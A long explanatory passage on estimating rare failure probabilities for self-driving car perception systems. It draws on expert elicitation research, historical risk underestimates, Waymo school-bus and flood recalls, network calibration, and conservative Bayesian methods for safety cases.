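Benjamin and colleagues also estimated what a careful analysis would have found at the time. They reran the reconstruction using the much lower probabilities that analysts would have given the two accident causes without the accidents. Just before the Challenger flight, the actual risk was about five times what such an analysis would have shown, and before the 87th flight it was about three times. This suggests that even analysts with good methods and no stake in the outcome would have underestimated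 the risk, because they did not yet know how dangerous the booster seals and the falling foam were.

A change made for an unrelated reason can also invalidate an estimate. After NASA stopped using Freon when applying foam to the external tank, more pieces of debris struck the Shuttle. This raised the recalculated risk of losing the crew by about 80%.

The nuclear estimate did better than the Shuttle managers' estimate, but the comparison rests on only three accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the Reactor Safety Study's figure had been correct for all the world's reactors, the chance of at least three such accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would still have been about 4%. The study also concerned US reactors, and of the three accidents only Three Mile Island happened in the US. But three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents would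 raise the observed rate.

Benjamin and colleagues consider Fukushima the only one of the three accidents to have come from a known risk. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, a problem the study had not included. At Chernobyl, the operators made kinds of errors that risk analyses did not then cover. Counting Fukushima alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the predicted rate. The study's estimate may therefore have been roughly right for the accidents it considered, but too low overall because it left others out. This reading is plausible, although it estimates a rate from a single accident.

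In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, Cross and Vesely (2018) counted 15 failures in 151 first and second flights of new launch vehicles, all from developers with at least five earlier successes. They explain that risk models usually predict a much lower rate because the models describe a mature vehicle, whose early faults engineers have already found and corrected. The average vehicle's risk on its first flight can be ten times its mature risk. An expert asked about a new release of perception software could similarly underestimate its failure rate by picturing how it will perform after a year of corrections.

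For older rockets, Benjamin and colleagues compared the initial risk from all causes with the part that came from causes engineers already understood. The total was about ten times that part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed in a great hurry, and about three times for the American Atlas. The two were about equal for Delta, which used better versions of parts that had failed on its predecessor, Thor.

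They use these ratios to suggest safety margins. For a new system with new technology, strong time pressure and managers who value cost or schedule at least as much as safety, they would add a margin of about four times the calculated risk, making the total five times the calculated risk. For the most rushed projects, the margin would be as much as nine times the calculated risk.

Such a margin would have improved some past estimates, but Benjamin and colleagues derived it from the same records, so those estimates can't test it independently. It also relies on unknown risks falling in proportion to known ones. They justify this by arguing that engineers often respond to a failure with improvements that also protect against other failures, but accept that narrow corrections don't have this effect. Suppose that known causes make a car miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and unknown causes one in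 100,000. Training on more images of the known situations might eliminate 99% of the known failures but leave the unknown ones. The total risk would then be 11 times the risk calculated from known causes, up from 1.1 times before the training.

These records probably exaggerate how often experts underestimate risk, because accidents prompt people to check old estimates. Estimates can also be too high. The optimists on the Nereid-UI panel expected about two failed missions and the pessimists six or seven, but only one mission failed. None of the records concerns a probability near one in a million. The rarest event in the table had an estimated probability of 1 in 20,000, and the evidence about it is still weak after about 15,000 reactor-years.

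### Other ways to ask for a small probability

Analysts have tried to make small probabilities easier to judge by changing the question. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, writes in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very small probability as zero, but tend to greatly overestimate it when asked to think about it.

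The wording of a question can affect estimates even more than its subject. In *Judged Lethality* (1983), Fischhoff and MacGregor asked people how deadly various illnesses were, using four wordings that all asked for the same ratio. Converted to a common scale, the typical estimates for influenza ranged from 6 to 511 deaths per 100,000 cases, depending on the wording. The true figure was 1. If engineers respond as these participants did, rewording the question alone could change a panel's estimate almost a hundredfold.

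**Probability scales.** *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* describes doctors who marked probabilities on a line with only 0, 0.5 and 1 labelled.

*How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that the doctors felt uncomfortable with the line because it gave them so little guidance. Such a line would be useless for perception failures, since one in a million lies a ten-thousandth of a millimetre from the end of a ten-centimetre scale. A logarithmic scale, with equal spaces between one in a thousand, one in 10,000 and so on, at least gives the engineer room to mark such small probabilities.

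**Frequencies and odds.** The same doctors tried to picture 100 patients with cancer of the oesophagus (the gullet) who shared certain characteristics, but found this very hard, if not impossible, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands. Questions based on lotteries took too long, and many described situations that the doctors found hard to imagine. For cars, the analyst can ask about a fleet instead. If 100,000 cars each drive 500 hours a year and meet a partly blocked lane every 50 hours, the fleet has a million such encounters a year. An engineer who puts the chance of failure at one in a million per encounter is then predicting about one failure a year. That prediction is easier to challenge, just as the managers' figure looked absurd once Feynman restated it in terms of daily launches.

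In a public survey connected with the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament on threats to humanity, asking for odds instead of percentages shifted estimates by several orders of magnitude. A member of the institute's staff thought the effect was probably smaller among experts, who had already formed views on the subject. The true probabilities are unknown, so the survey cannot show whether the change made estimates more accurate.

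**Comparisons with known risks.** Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put an American's annual risk of dying in a flood at 1 in 8 million and in an earthquake at 1 in 9 million. Figures like these help an engineer understand what a very small probability means, but they can also anchor the engineer's own estimates. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues told some participants how many Americans die each year in road accidents and others the much smaller number who die by electrocution. Those given the road figure made higher estimates for other causes of death. An analyst who uses comparisons should therefore offer several, spread across the range of plausible answers.

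Splitting the question into steps is the remedy with the best evidence of improving accuracy. In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people to estimate quantities either directly or by estimating simpler parts and multiplying them. Splitting the question improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often made other estimates worse. The quantities were large numbers with known values, so the result may not apply fully to tiny probabilities.

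The arithmetic also favours splitting when engineers know the parts well. Suppose a failure probability is the product of four quantities, and an engineer can judge each to within a factor of three. If the errors are independent, the product is accurate to within about a factor of nine, with the same confidence. If all four errors go in the same direction, it can be wrong by a factor of 81. Splitting also doesn't account for causes missing from the list, as the record of the Reactor Safety Study suggests.

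**Discussion between experts.** The institute's tournament brought together subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the specialists were more pessimistic, especially about artificial intelligence in the long run. The participants had four months and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The tournament could not establish whether the superforecasters' better-tested record or the specialists' greater knowledge of the subject mattered more for events that may never happen.

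*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes making up for the missing outcomes by scoring forecasters on how well they predict one another's judgements. This can show whether an engineer understands why colleagues disagree. But if the whole panel has overlooked the same triggering condition, every member can predict the others' estimates well and still misjudge how likely the car's perception system is to fail.

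Analysts can make the seed questions more like the target by asking about rare events already counted in a large population. They could ask how often radars in an existing customer fleet stop working per million hours, or how often an older braking system has braked without cause. An engineer whose 90% ranges repeatedly miss these rates by a factor of 100 should get little weight on a question about a one-in-a-million probability. An engineer who does well has shown that they can judge rare failures of familiar equipment, which is much closer to the target task than estimating a 1.3% miss rate on a test track. The new release may still fail for reasons that the older equipment never encountered.

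## Why learned perception is hard to judge

An engineer predicting how often an existing type of radar will stop working has records of similar radars, knows how the parts wear out and has seen whether earlier predictions were right. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about how far to trust experts, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that skilled judgement requires a subject with stable regularities and a long time to learn them from prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters meet both requirements. An engineer judging rare failures of learned perception has less evidence, because the software keeps changing, nobody fully understands how it works and the most dangerous failures rarely happen in tests.

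### When past cases stop being comparable

If earlier releases of a pedestrian detector each missed about one person in 10,000, an engineer can expect the next release to do about as well, as long as it resembles them in the ways that affect its miss rate, which are hard to know in advance.

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a software change that had no obvious connection to buses. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the company's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the lights were still flashing, because the software wrongly determined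 that it was in the way. The feature hadn't caused this behaviour before, so an expert relying on its record would have had no reason to expect it.

The engineer also has to decide which past releases to count. Suppose that 2 of the last 40 releases introduced a dangerous fault, and that both were among the 8 that changed how the software predicts what other road users will do (invented figures). The estimated chance that the next such release introduces a dangerous fault is 5% if the engineer counts all 40 releases and 25% if only the 8 count. The 8 releases are more relevant, but they are a very small sample.

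New sensors and new cities raise the same problem. Even an unchanged car on familiar streets can meet something new. Adee and colleagues point out that new phenomena can appear on the road after engineers have drawn up an adequate list of triggering conditions. Electric scooters, for instance, were rare in traffic until a few years ago.

### Causes that nobody specified

Engineers can often predict where conventional software will fail by reading it. If they read that a program ignores every object shorter than 50 centimetres, they know it will ignore a crawling toddler. For a learned detector, developers supply labelled examples and a training procedure, which sets the values of millions of internal weights. Nobody writes a rule for what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers have no such rule to read when they want to predict which pedestrians the detector will miss.

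Developers can even be wrong about whether a network uses the information they give it. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to improve a learned planner, the software that chooses a car's path and speed. In simulation, the planner received detections from roadside sensors, which can pick up pedestrians hidden from the car. One version came 2.6 centimetres closer on average to matching the driver it was trained to imitate, but slowed less often when that driver braked. In another version, roadside data from an unrelated moment changed the planned speed as much as the correct data did.

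The training data explained this. The driver braked 7,158 times in the data, but never for a road user ahead whom only the roadside sensor could detect. The planner therefore had no examples to teach it to slow down for such a person. A detector also learns only from the examples it receives.

Engineers understand the sensors well enough to predict when the signal will be poor. They know, for example, that low sun can overwhelm a camera and that spray scatters a lidar's laser light. But they have to test the network to find out what it does with a poor signal. Knowing what causes a poor signal therefore helps them list dangerous conditions more than it helps them judge whether the failure rate is one in 100,000 or one in a million.

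### What feedback engineers get

Engineers get plenty of feedback on common errors. A labelled test set shows within hours how often a new release misses cyclists at dusk. Replaying recorded drives shows which objects the new release detects later than the previous one did, and customers' cars can send back recordings of hard braking. An engineer who wrote down a prediction before each test could learn fairly quickly to judge error rates of around 1%.

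Simulation also lets engineers test situations that would be dangerous to stage. Li and colleagues ran 72 scenarios, then repeated them after erasing nearby pedestrians from the car's camera images and lidar data, while leaving them visible to a roadside sensor. Their own system, CoSel, collided in 17 scenarios before the erasure and 19 after. CoDriving, an existing system that also uses roadside data, collided in 19 before and 32 after. By predicting these figures and then seeing the results, an engineer would have learned something about how much each system depends on the car's own sensors, at least in simulation.

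Near misses provide some information about rarer failures. Suppose a car detects pedestrians with less than 15 metres to spare in one encounter in 100, less than 10 metres in one in 1,000 and less than 5 metres in one in 10,000. Extending this trend suggests that it will detect them too late in about one encounter in 100,000. The estimate assumes that detections made too late have the same causes as those made slightly late. It leaves out a pedestrian whom the software never detects, perhaps because she is carrying a large mirror.

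Good results on recordings can also fail to carry over to driving. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise paths that would lead to a collision. On recordings it had not seen in training, it gave a colliding path a higher risk than a safe one about 94.5% of the time. They then tested it on 19 simulated drives in which the car had hit a pedestrian stepping into the lane. Using the network to choose among the planner's final options would have prevented only one of the collisions. In the other 18, the planner had discarded every safe speed before the network compared the options.

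Feedback on the most dangerous failures is scarce even for a large fleet. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If the number is 3,000, a week without a violation would support a claim of fewer than one violation in 1,000 encounters, by the 3/p rule. Supporting a claim of fewer than one in a million would take about 19 years without a violation.

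An accident may also reveal little about perception. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. If that is correct, the collision should not count against an engineer's prediction that the car would miss few pedestrians.

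### Conditions missing from the list

An expert can rate only the triggering conditions that somebody has thought of. The full failure probability has two parts:

failure probability = contribution of listed conditions + (probability of an unlisted condition × probability of failure when one occurs).

Suppose the conditions that experts list contribute one failure per million encounters. If one encounter in 1,000 involves an unlisted condition, and the system fails in 1% of those, the unlisted conditions contribute ten failures per million. The experts could judge every listed condition correctly and still give a total that is one-eleventh of the true rate. An analyst should ask for a separate estimate of the failures from unlisted conditions and the reasons behind that estimate.

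The lidar study by Adee and colleagues shows one way to search for missing conditions. For each object in the test data, they looked up the probability their Bayesian network gave the actual outcome, such as a miss. They then calculated what share of the training data had outcomes at least as improbable. A scene was worth examining if more than 5% of its objects fell among the most improbable 5%.

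Two experts examined these scenes and proposed ten possible explanations for the unexpected misses. Of the 90 times they mentioned an explanation, 20 were for traffic density, 20 for vehicle dimensions, five for cars loaded on a trailer, two for construction and one for a road divider.

Statisticians can use such counts to estimate what is still missing. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

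probability that the next observation is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. To see why, imagine setting one of the n observations aside at random. It is of a kind absent from the others only if it was the sole example of its kind, which has probability f₁/n.

The road divider was the only explanation mentioned just once, so the estimate for the lidar study is 1/90, or about 1%. This suggests that the experts had already named nearly all the explanations they would give for similar scenes. But the formula assumes independent observations from the same source, and the 90 mentions came from only 33 scenes, nearly all on motorways. The estimate also ignores the 29 scenes in which the experts found no explanation. If each of those had its own unrecognised cause, 30 of 119 observations would be causes seen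 only once, and the estimate would rise to about 25%.

The formula is also of little use for very small probabilities. The smallest nonzero value it can give is 1/n, so estimating a remainder of one in a million requires at least a million independent encounters, each with its conditions correctly identified.

Capture–recapture, which ecologists use to count animals, needs two separate lists. Suppose one team names 20 triggering conditions and another names 15, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the conditions that exist, there are 15/0.6 = 25. The teams named 23 between them, so both missed about two.

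This calculation assumes that the teams worked independently and that every condition was equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers from one company who have read the same standards and watched the same recordings will tend to overlook the same things. Their lists will overlap more, and the estimate of missing conditions will be too low. Even a correct estimate of two missing conditions would not show how often they occur or how dangerous they are.

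Adee and colleagues' method has a similar limit. They assume that the rare condition appears in the test data but not in the training data, and they acknowledge that this may not hold. The network may learn to treat the condition's effects as normal if it occurs in both sets, and the method can't find the condition if it occurs in neither. Adding a safety margin, as Benjamin and colleagues proposed for spacecraft, avoids the search for rare conditions but requires assuming that the new system has about as many unknown risks as the earlier projects used to set the margin.

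### Network confidence

When a learned detector reports an object, it attaches a network confidence between 0 and 1, such as 0.97 for a pedestrian. This number applies to one reported object in one image, while a failure probability per demand covers all the encounters that cars will have. A confidence of 0.97 therefore can't be read as a 3% probability of failure per demand.

If a detector is well calibrated, about 97% of the objects it reports with a confidence of 0.97 are really there. But a pedestrian it doesn't report has no confidence value, so a well-calibrated detector could still miss half of all pedestrians.

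Many networks produce these numbers with a formula called softmax. The network gives each possible class a score, raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. Scores of 6 for a pedestrian, 1 for a cyclist and 0 for a car give a confidence of 99.1% that the object is a pedestrian. If the network has only these three classes, their confidences add up to 100% even when the object is a statue. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026) note in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* that networks predicting lane changes can be highly confident when they are wrong or when the input differs from their training data.

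Developers can reduce overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a constant, a method called temperature scaling. Dividing by 2 lowers the 99.1% to 88.3% without changing which class comes first. Kılınç and colleagues cite a driving-prediction model whose average calibration error fell from 0.043 to 0.038 with this method. Developers choose the constant using a separate set of recordings, so it may be wrong for conditions missing from those recordings.

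The figures of 0.043 and 0.038 are expected calibration errors. To calculate this measure, an analyst sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence c and observed frequency f in each bin, and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / n) × |c_b − f_b|,

where bin b contains n_b of the n outputs. Suppose a network gives every path a collision risk of zero, and one path in 1,000 leads to a collision. Its calibration error is only 0.001, although it can't tell a safe path from a dangerous one.

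Li and colleagues found large errors at the low end in a less artificial case. Their system predicts where road users will go and calculates the risk of following a given path. If eᵢ is the probability that detected road user i really exists, and hᵢ is the probability that this person or vehicle would then be in the way, the calculation amounts to

risk = 1 − (1 − e₁h₁) × (1 − e₂h₂) × … × (1 − eₙhₙ).

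This formula has no term for a road user that no sensor detects, so if nobody else is in the way, the calculated risk is exactly zero.

They tested the calculation on 89,430 simulated paths, each lasting four seconds at constant speed, and checked which ones hit another road user.

| Detections used | Average calibration error of the risk | Share of zero-risk paths that hit a road user |
|---|---|---|
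| The car's own | 0.074 | 7.1% |
| The car's and the roadside sensor's | 0.073 | 2.9% |
| All sources, including other cars | 0.079 | 2.4% |

Among paths with a predicted risk of zero, the share that hit somebody fell by almost two thirds as more detections became available, but the average error hardly changed and was highest when this share was lowest. Over most of the scale, the predictions also overestimated the risk. With the roadside sensor, a predicted risk of 35% corresponded to an observed frequency of 24%, and 75% corresponded to 57%. An engineer who saw only these figures might have concluded that the system was cautious.

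The 7.1% is not a crash rate, because the car would often not have chosen to drive the test paths. Some of the error also came from sources other than predicting movement, since 1.8% of the zero-risk paths still ended in contact when Li and colleagues used road users' actual future movements. In complete simulated drives with the roadside sensor, none of the 31 collisions with other road users came after three seconds of zero predicted risk, but 5 of 19 collisions did when they erased pedestrians from the car's own sensor data.

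Network confidence can still help experts, for instance by picking out images for them to examine. But to support a claim about very small risks, an analyst has to separately check the outcomes of cases where the network's output was near zero, and the 3/p rule applies to those cases too.

### Missing tests of experts' predictions

No published study appears to have tested engineers' or language models' predictions of a perception system's failure rate against measured rates. Adee and colleagues compared experts' suggested triggering conditions with data, but the experts gave no probabilities. Wu and colleagues compared language models' hazard ratings with engineers' ratings, not with failures on the road. The evidence that elicitation works therefore comes from other subjects, such as aircraft losses and medicine.

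A company could run such a study at little extra cost. Before a new release's usual replay tests, each engineer would give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the miss rate under 20 or 30 conditions. Language models could answer the same questions from the same documents. With 100,000 independent encounters per condition, a true miss rate of one in 10,000 would produce about ten misses, enough to measure the rate to within roughly 30%. The results would show whether the engineers' estimates get worse as the miss rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. Extending the results to one in a million would still require an assumption, but it could be based on a measured trend. Companies may already have such records, unpublished.

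### Two fixes at Waymo

In two Waymo recalls, the company was confident in a fix, but new evidence about it emerged after release. Waymo published no elicited probability that either fix would work, so the cases can't show that an expert's estimate was wrong. Perception may not have caused either problem. Successful software updates rarely make the news, so these cases also can't show how often fixes fail.

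The first school bus event that Waymo traced to the August 2025 release happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November, after what it called successful validation. Its recall report of 10 December covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 citations and no collisions.

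Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its recent software changes were sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service around schools. The Austin school district had already documented 19 incidents, according to a 24 November email from Topka, the head of defect investigations at NHTSA. Blad reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026, and that the district said violations had continued after the fix.

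In one of the later incidents, on 12 January, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, adds that five other vehicles passed the bus. If an expert were asked only how often the software fails to detect a school bus, their estimate would not include the chance of a wrong answer from the assistant.

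In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether Waymo's November 2025 fix had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the regulator as saying "a majority of incidents" came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true if the fix was inadequate and later changes worked better. If Waymo's engineers had recorded in November 2025 how many violations they expected over the next six months, anyone with a full count could now score their forecast.

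**Flooded roads.** On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into a creek. Since the car had detected the water, the main fault may have been in how it responded.

The recall, filed on 6 May, covers 3,791 vehicles and software dating back to March 2022, so the weakness may have gone unnoticed for up to four years. Waymo had no permanent fix ready. On the day of the incident, it began restricting when and where its cars could drive to avoid an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports that the company believed it could fix the software without interrupting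 service.

A month later, on 20 May, several Waymos got stuck in floodwater in Atlanta. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a ride in which the car got stuck three times and a remote agent had to reverse it out twice. Waymo said the streets had flooded before the weather service issued a flash-flood advisory, which is one of the inputs the company uses to decide where its cars may drive. Waymo then suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

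By then, flooding was on Waymo's list of dangerous conditions, but the interim limits worked only if the company could tell in time where roads would flood. An expert judging these limits would have had to estimate both how often a road floods without warning and how the car behaves in water. A burst water main can also flood a road, and Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how its cars would respond to one.

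## Combining judged probabilities with test data in a safety case

Once the five engineers have given their probabilities and the tests are finished, the company has to decide whether to release the car. It sets out its reasoning in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) quotes a standard that requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The main claim might be that the software misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000. Smaller claims support it, and each needs evidence, such as a test report, a fault analysis or an expert's judgement.

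Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, trace safety cases to a British committee of the 1970s. The committee found that detailed safety rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect. Britain therefore began requiring operators to assess their own risks and justify their precautions. The oil, gas and railway industries now use safety cases, and ISO 26262 requires one for cars, as Hobbs notes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015).

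In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain how regulators can certify airliners that nobody can test for long enough to demonstrate the required failure rate. Engineers start out confident that the system contains few or no critical faults, and testing adds to that confidence. A car company can make the same argument, but it needs a rule for how much test results should raise its confidence.

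### Updating a full prior

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining a judged probability with test data. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that represents belief about the failure probability before the test data are counted. For each possible failure probability, the analyst multiplies the prior by the chance of getting the observed test results if that value were true, then rescales the products so that they total 1. The result is the posterior distribution.

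A common choice of prior is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β. It works as if the expert had already seen α failures and β successes. After k failures in n demands, the mean of the posterior is

(α + k) / (α + β + n).

When α and β are both 1, this is the BMW team's rule of adding one to the failures and two to the trials.

An expert rarely has a whole probability distribution in mind. The table shows two priors with the same mean. One has α = 1 and β = 9,999. The other has α = 0.1 and β = 999.9, which places more probability close to zero but also gives it a longer upper tail.

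| Evidence | Mean with the first prior | Mean with the second prior |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 demands, no failures | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 demands, one failure | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

The two priors give the same mean if the test produces a failure, but their means differ by a factor of 5.5 if it produces none, which is the result the company hopes for. An expert who was asked only for a mean has no reason to prefer either curve. Zhao and colleagues warn that analysts often choose a curve for mathematical convenience, and so add assumptions that nobody has justified. These assumptions do little harm when the data outweigh the prior, but the conclusion can depend heavily on them when there are no failures.

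### Asking for fewer beliefs

In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states a few beliefs instead of a whole probability curve, and the analyst computes the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the data. In the simplest version, the expert gives only a confidence, a, that the failure probability is no higher than some strict target, such as one in a million. The company wants to support the weaker claim that the failure probability is at most b.

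With probability a, the system meets the strict target, and it will almost certainly get through n demands without a failure. With probability 1 − a, it doesn't meet the target, and the expert has not said how bad it would then be. A very bad system would probably fail during the test, so a clean test makes that possibility unlikely. The least favourable assumption is that the failure probability is just above b. The claim is then false, but the system still has a chance of (1 − b)^n of passing. Bayes' theorem gives a worst-case confidence in the claim of

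a / (a + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n).

Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that the software misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000, so b is 10⁻⁴.

| Confidence in the strict target before testing | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,400 |
| 50% | 29,400 |
| 80% | 15,600 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | None |

If an expert is 50% confident, the method requires about as many test demands as the 3/p rule, which gives 30,000. If the expert is 10% confident, it requires far more, so the method can require more testing than a calculation that ignores expert opinion.

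The formula is an approximation that works when the strict target is far below 1/n. With a strict target of one in 100,000, the number of demands required would rise from 7,500 to 8,300. Claims closer to the strict target require more testing, and no amount of testing can support a claim below it, because the expert has expressed no belief about lower failure probabilities.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to road deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. With the method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles, and one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

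The least favourable prior also depends on what the analyst wants to calculate. If an expert is 90% confident that the system meets the strict target and a test gives 30,000 clean demands, the possibility that the system misses the target adds 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ to the mean failure probability under the prior least favourable to the claim about 10⁻⁴. Under the prior least favourable for the mean itself, it adds 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, more than twice as much. The risk chain uses the mean, so an analyst who reused the first prior there would underestimate the risk while believing the figure to be conservative.

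### Defending the judged number

If the expert's confidence rises from 50% to 90%, the company needs about 22,000 fewer test demands, and at 95% it needs no testing at all. Because the expert's number replaces test results, the company has to defend it as carefully as it would defend those results.

Most of the final confidence that the system meets the strict target comes from the expert. The expert's confidence of 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1. The 7,500 test demands raise the confidence to 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, which only roughly doubles the odds.

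The method makes worst-case assumptions about anything the expert leaves unspecified, but it uses the expert's stated confidence without correction. Suppose only 60% of the claims experts make with 90% confidence turn out to be true. The Skua experts' 90% ranges were right less often than that. After 7,500 clean demands, the worst-case confidence would then be 76% instead of 95%, and the test results would not reveal the mistake. The company would need about 25,000 demands to reach 95%.

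*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how an assessor might justify each belief. Its example is a monitor that checks the car's driving plan and either allows it or intervenes. The strict target comes from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle, which engineers divide among its components. The confidence that the monitor meets this target comes from a structured elicitation, after the assessor has considered independent tests, the quality of the development work and experience with comparable systems. Salako and Muhammad accept that this evidence does not determine a single correct value, and they recommend repeating the calculation with each value if several are defensible.

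The assessor also states how good the monitor could possibly be, because no such system is perfect. This belief can set one lower limit on the total failure probability, or separate limits for missed dangers and false alarms. To show that learned perception always makes some errors, Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison that found persistent errors in 16 pedestrian detectors across six datasets. The comparison is good evidence that the limit is above zero, but results from detectors that fail often can't establish whether it is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻¹⁵. That difference can matter a great deal once a failure has occurred.

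Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, try to base the prior on measurements of the network. They estimate how often different inputs will arise in use and how often small changes to those inputs make the network misclassify them. They combine the two into a probability of misclassification for a random input, intended partly as the prior knowledge that Zhao and colleagues' method requires. This gives an elicitation panel firmer evidence to discuss than the quality of the development process. The estimate still relies on a judgement about which inputs the car will meet, and it can't account for a triggering condition missing from those inputs.

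### What a single failure does

Suppose that, before the test, the assessor was 90% confident that the monitor's failure probability was at most one in a million, and believed that neither missed dangers nor false alarms could be rarer than one in ten million. If the monitor then makes 7,500 correct decisions followed by one wrong one, the worst-case confidence in the claim of 10⁻⁴ falls from 95% to under 2%. To return to 95%, the monitor would need about 77,000 decisions in total with no further failures.

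An assessor using the classical method, with no prior belief, would need only 47,000. The strong belief reduces the testing needed as long as there are no failures, but increases it after one. A monitor that met the strict target would hardly ever fail so early, so the failure is strong evidence that this monitor does not meet it. Zhao and colleagues find the same effect for the whole car. After one death, supporting a claim of about four deaths per billion miles takes 3.9 billion miles with the 90% belief, but 1.15 billion with a prior that treats every rate as equally plausible.

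Surprisingly, setting the lower limits closer to zero also makes it harder for the company to recover from a failure. If the assessor thinks that each type of error could be as rare as one in a billion, the 77,000 decisions become about 124,000, because assuming that the best possible monitor is better makes the failure harder to reconcile with a good monitor. An assessor might choose a high limit to be cautious about the technology, but this would make recovery easier.

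In Salako and Muhammad's own, much more extreme example, the assessor is 90% confident that the monitor fails less than about once in nine billion decisions, and sets the lower limit on the probability of each type of error at 10⁻¹⁵. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, the monitor would need about ten trillion more correct decisions to restore the assessor's confidence. If the assessor sets a limit only for the total failure probability, no number of correct decisions is enough, because a monitor that met the target might never make one of the two types of error, and a single error of that type would rule out such a monitor.

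### When the data leave out details

These results apply when the assessor knows whether the failure was a missed danger or a false alarm, but many records contain only the number of failures. Ignoring the type can be unsafe, even though the method always looks for the least favourable conclusion. In Salako and Muhammad's example, an assessor who doesn't know the type needs only about a thousandth as many additional decisions as one who does.

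A monitor that just met the target would be expected to fail about a hundred times in 900 billion decisions, so one failure of unknown type is not surprising. If the assessor knows that the failure was a false alarm, a less favourable explanation is possible. A monitor that met the target might make almost all of its errors by missing dangers, and then even one false alarm would be very surprising. The method gives the least favourable conclusion for the data and model that the analyst supplies, but a more detailed model can give a worse one.

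The size of this effect depends on how extreme the claim is. In the earlier example with a claim of 10⁻⁴, an assessor who didn't know the type would calculate about 70,000 decisions instead of 77,000. A company with a modest claim could reasonably accept that difference. For a claim near one in ten billion, the missing detail could determine whether the safety case is feasible.

When it is not known whether each failure was a missed danger or a false alarm, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. Two failures, for example, could be two missed dangers, two false alarms, or one of each.

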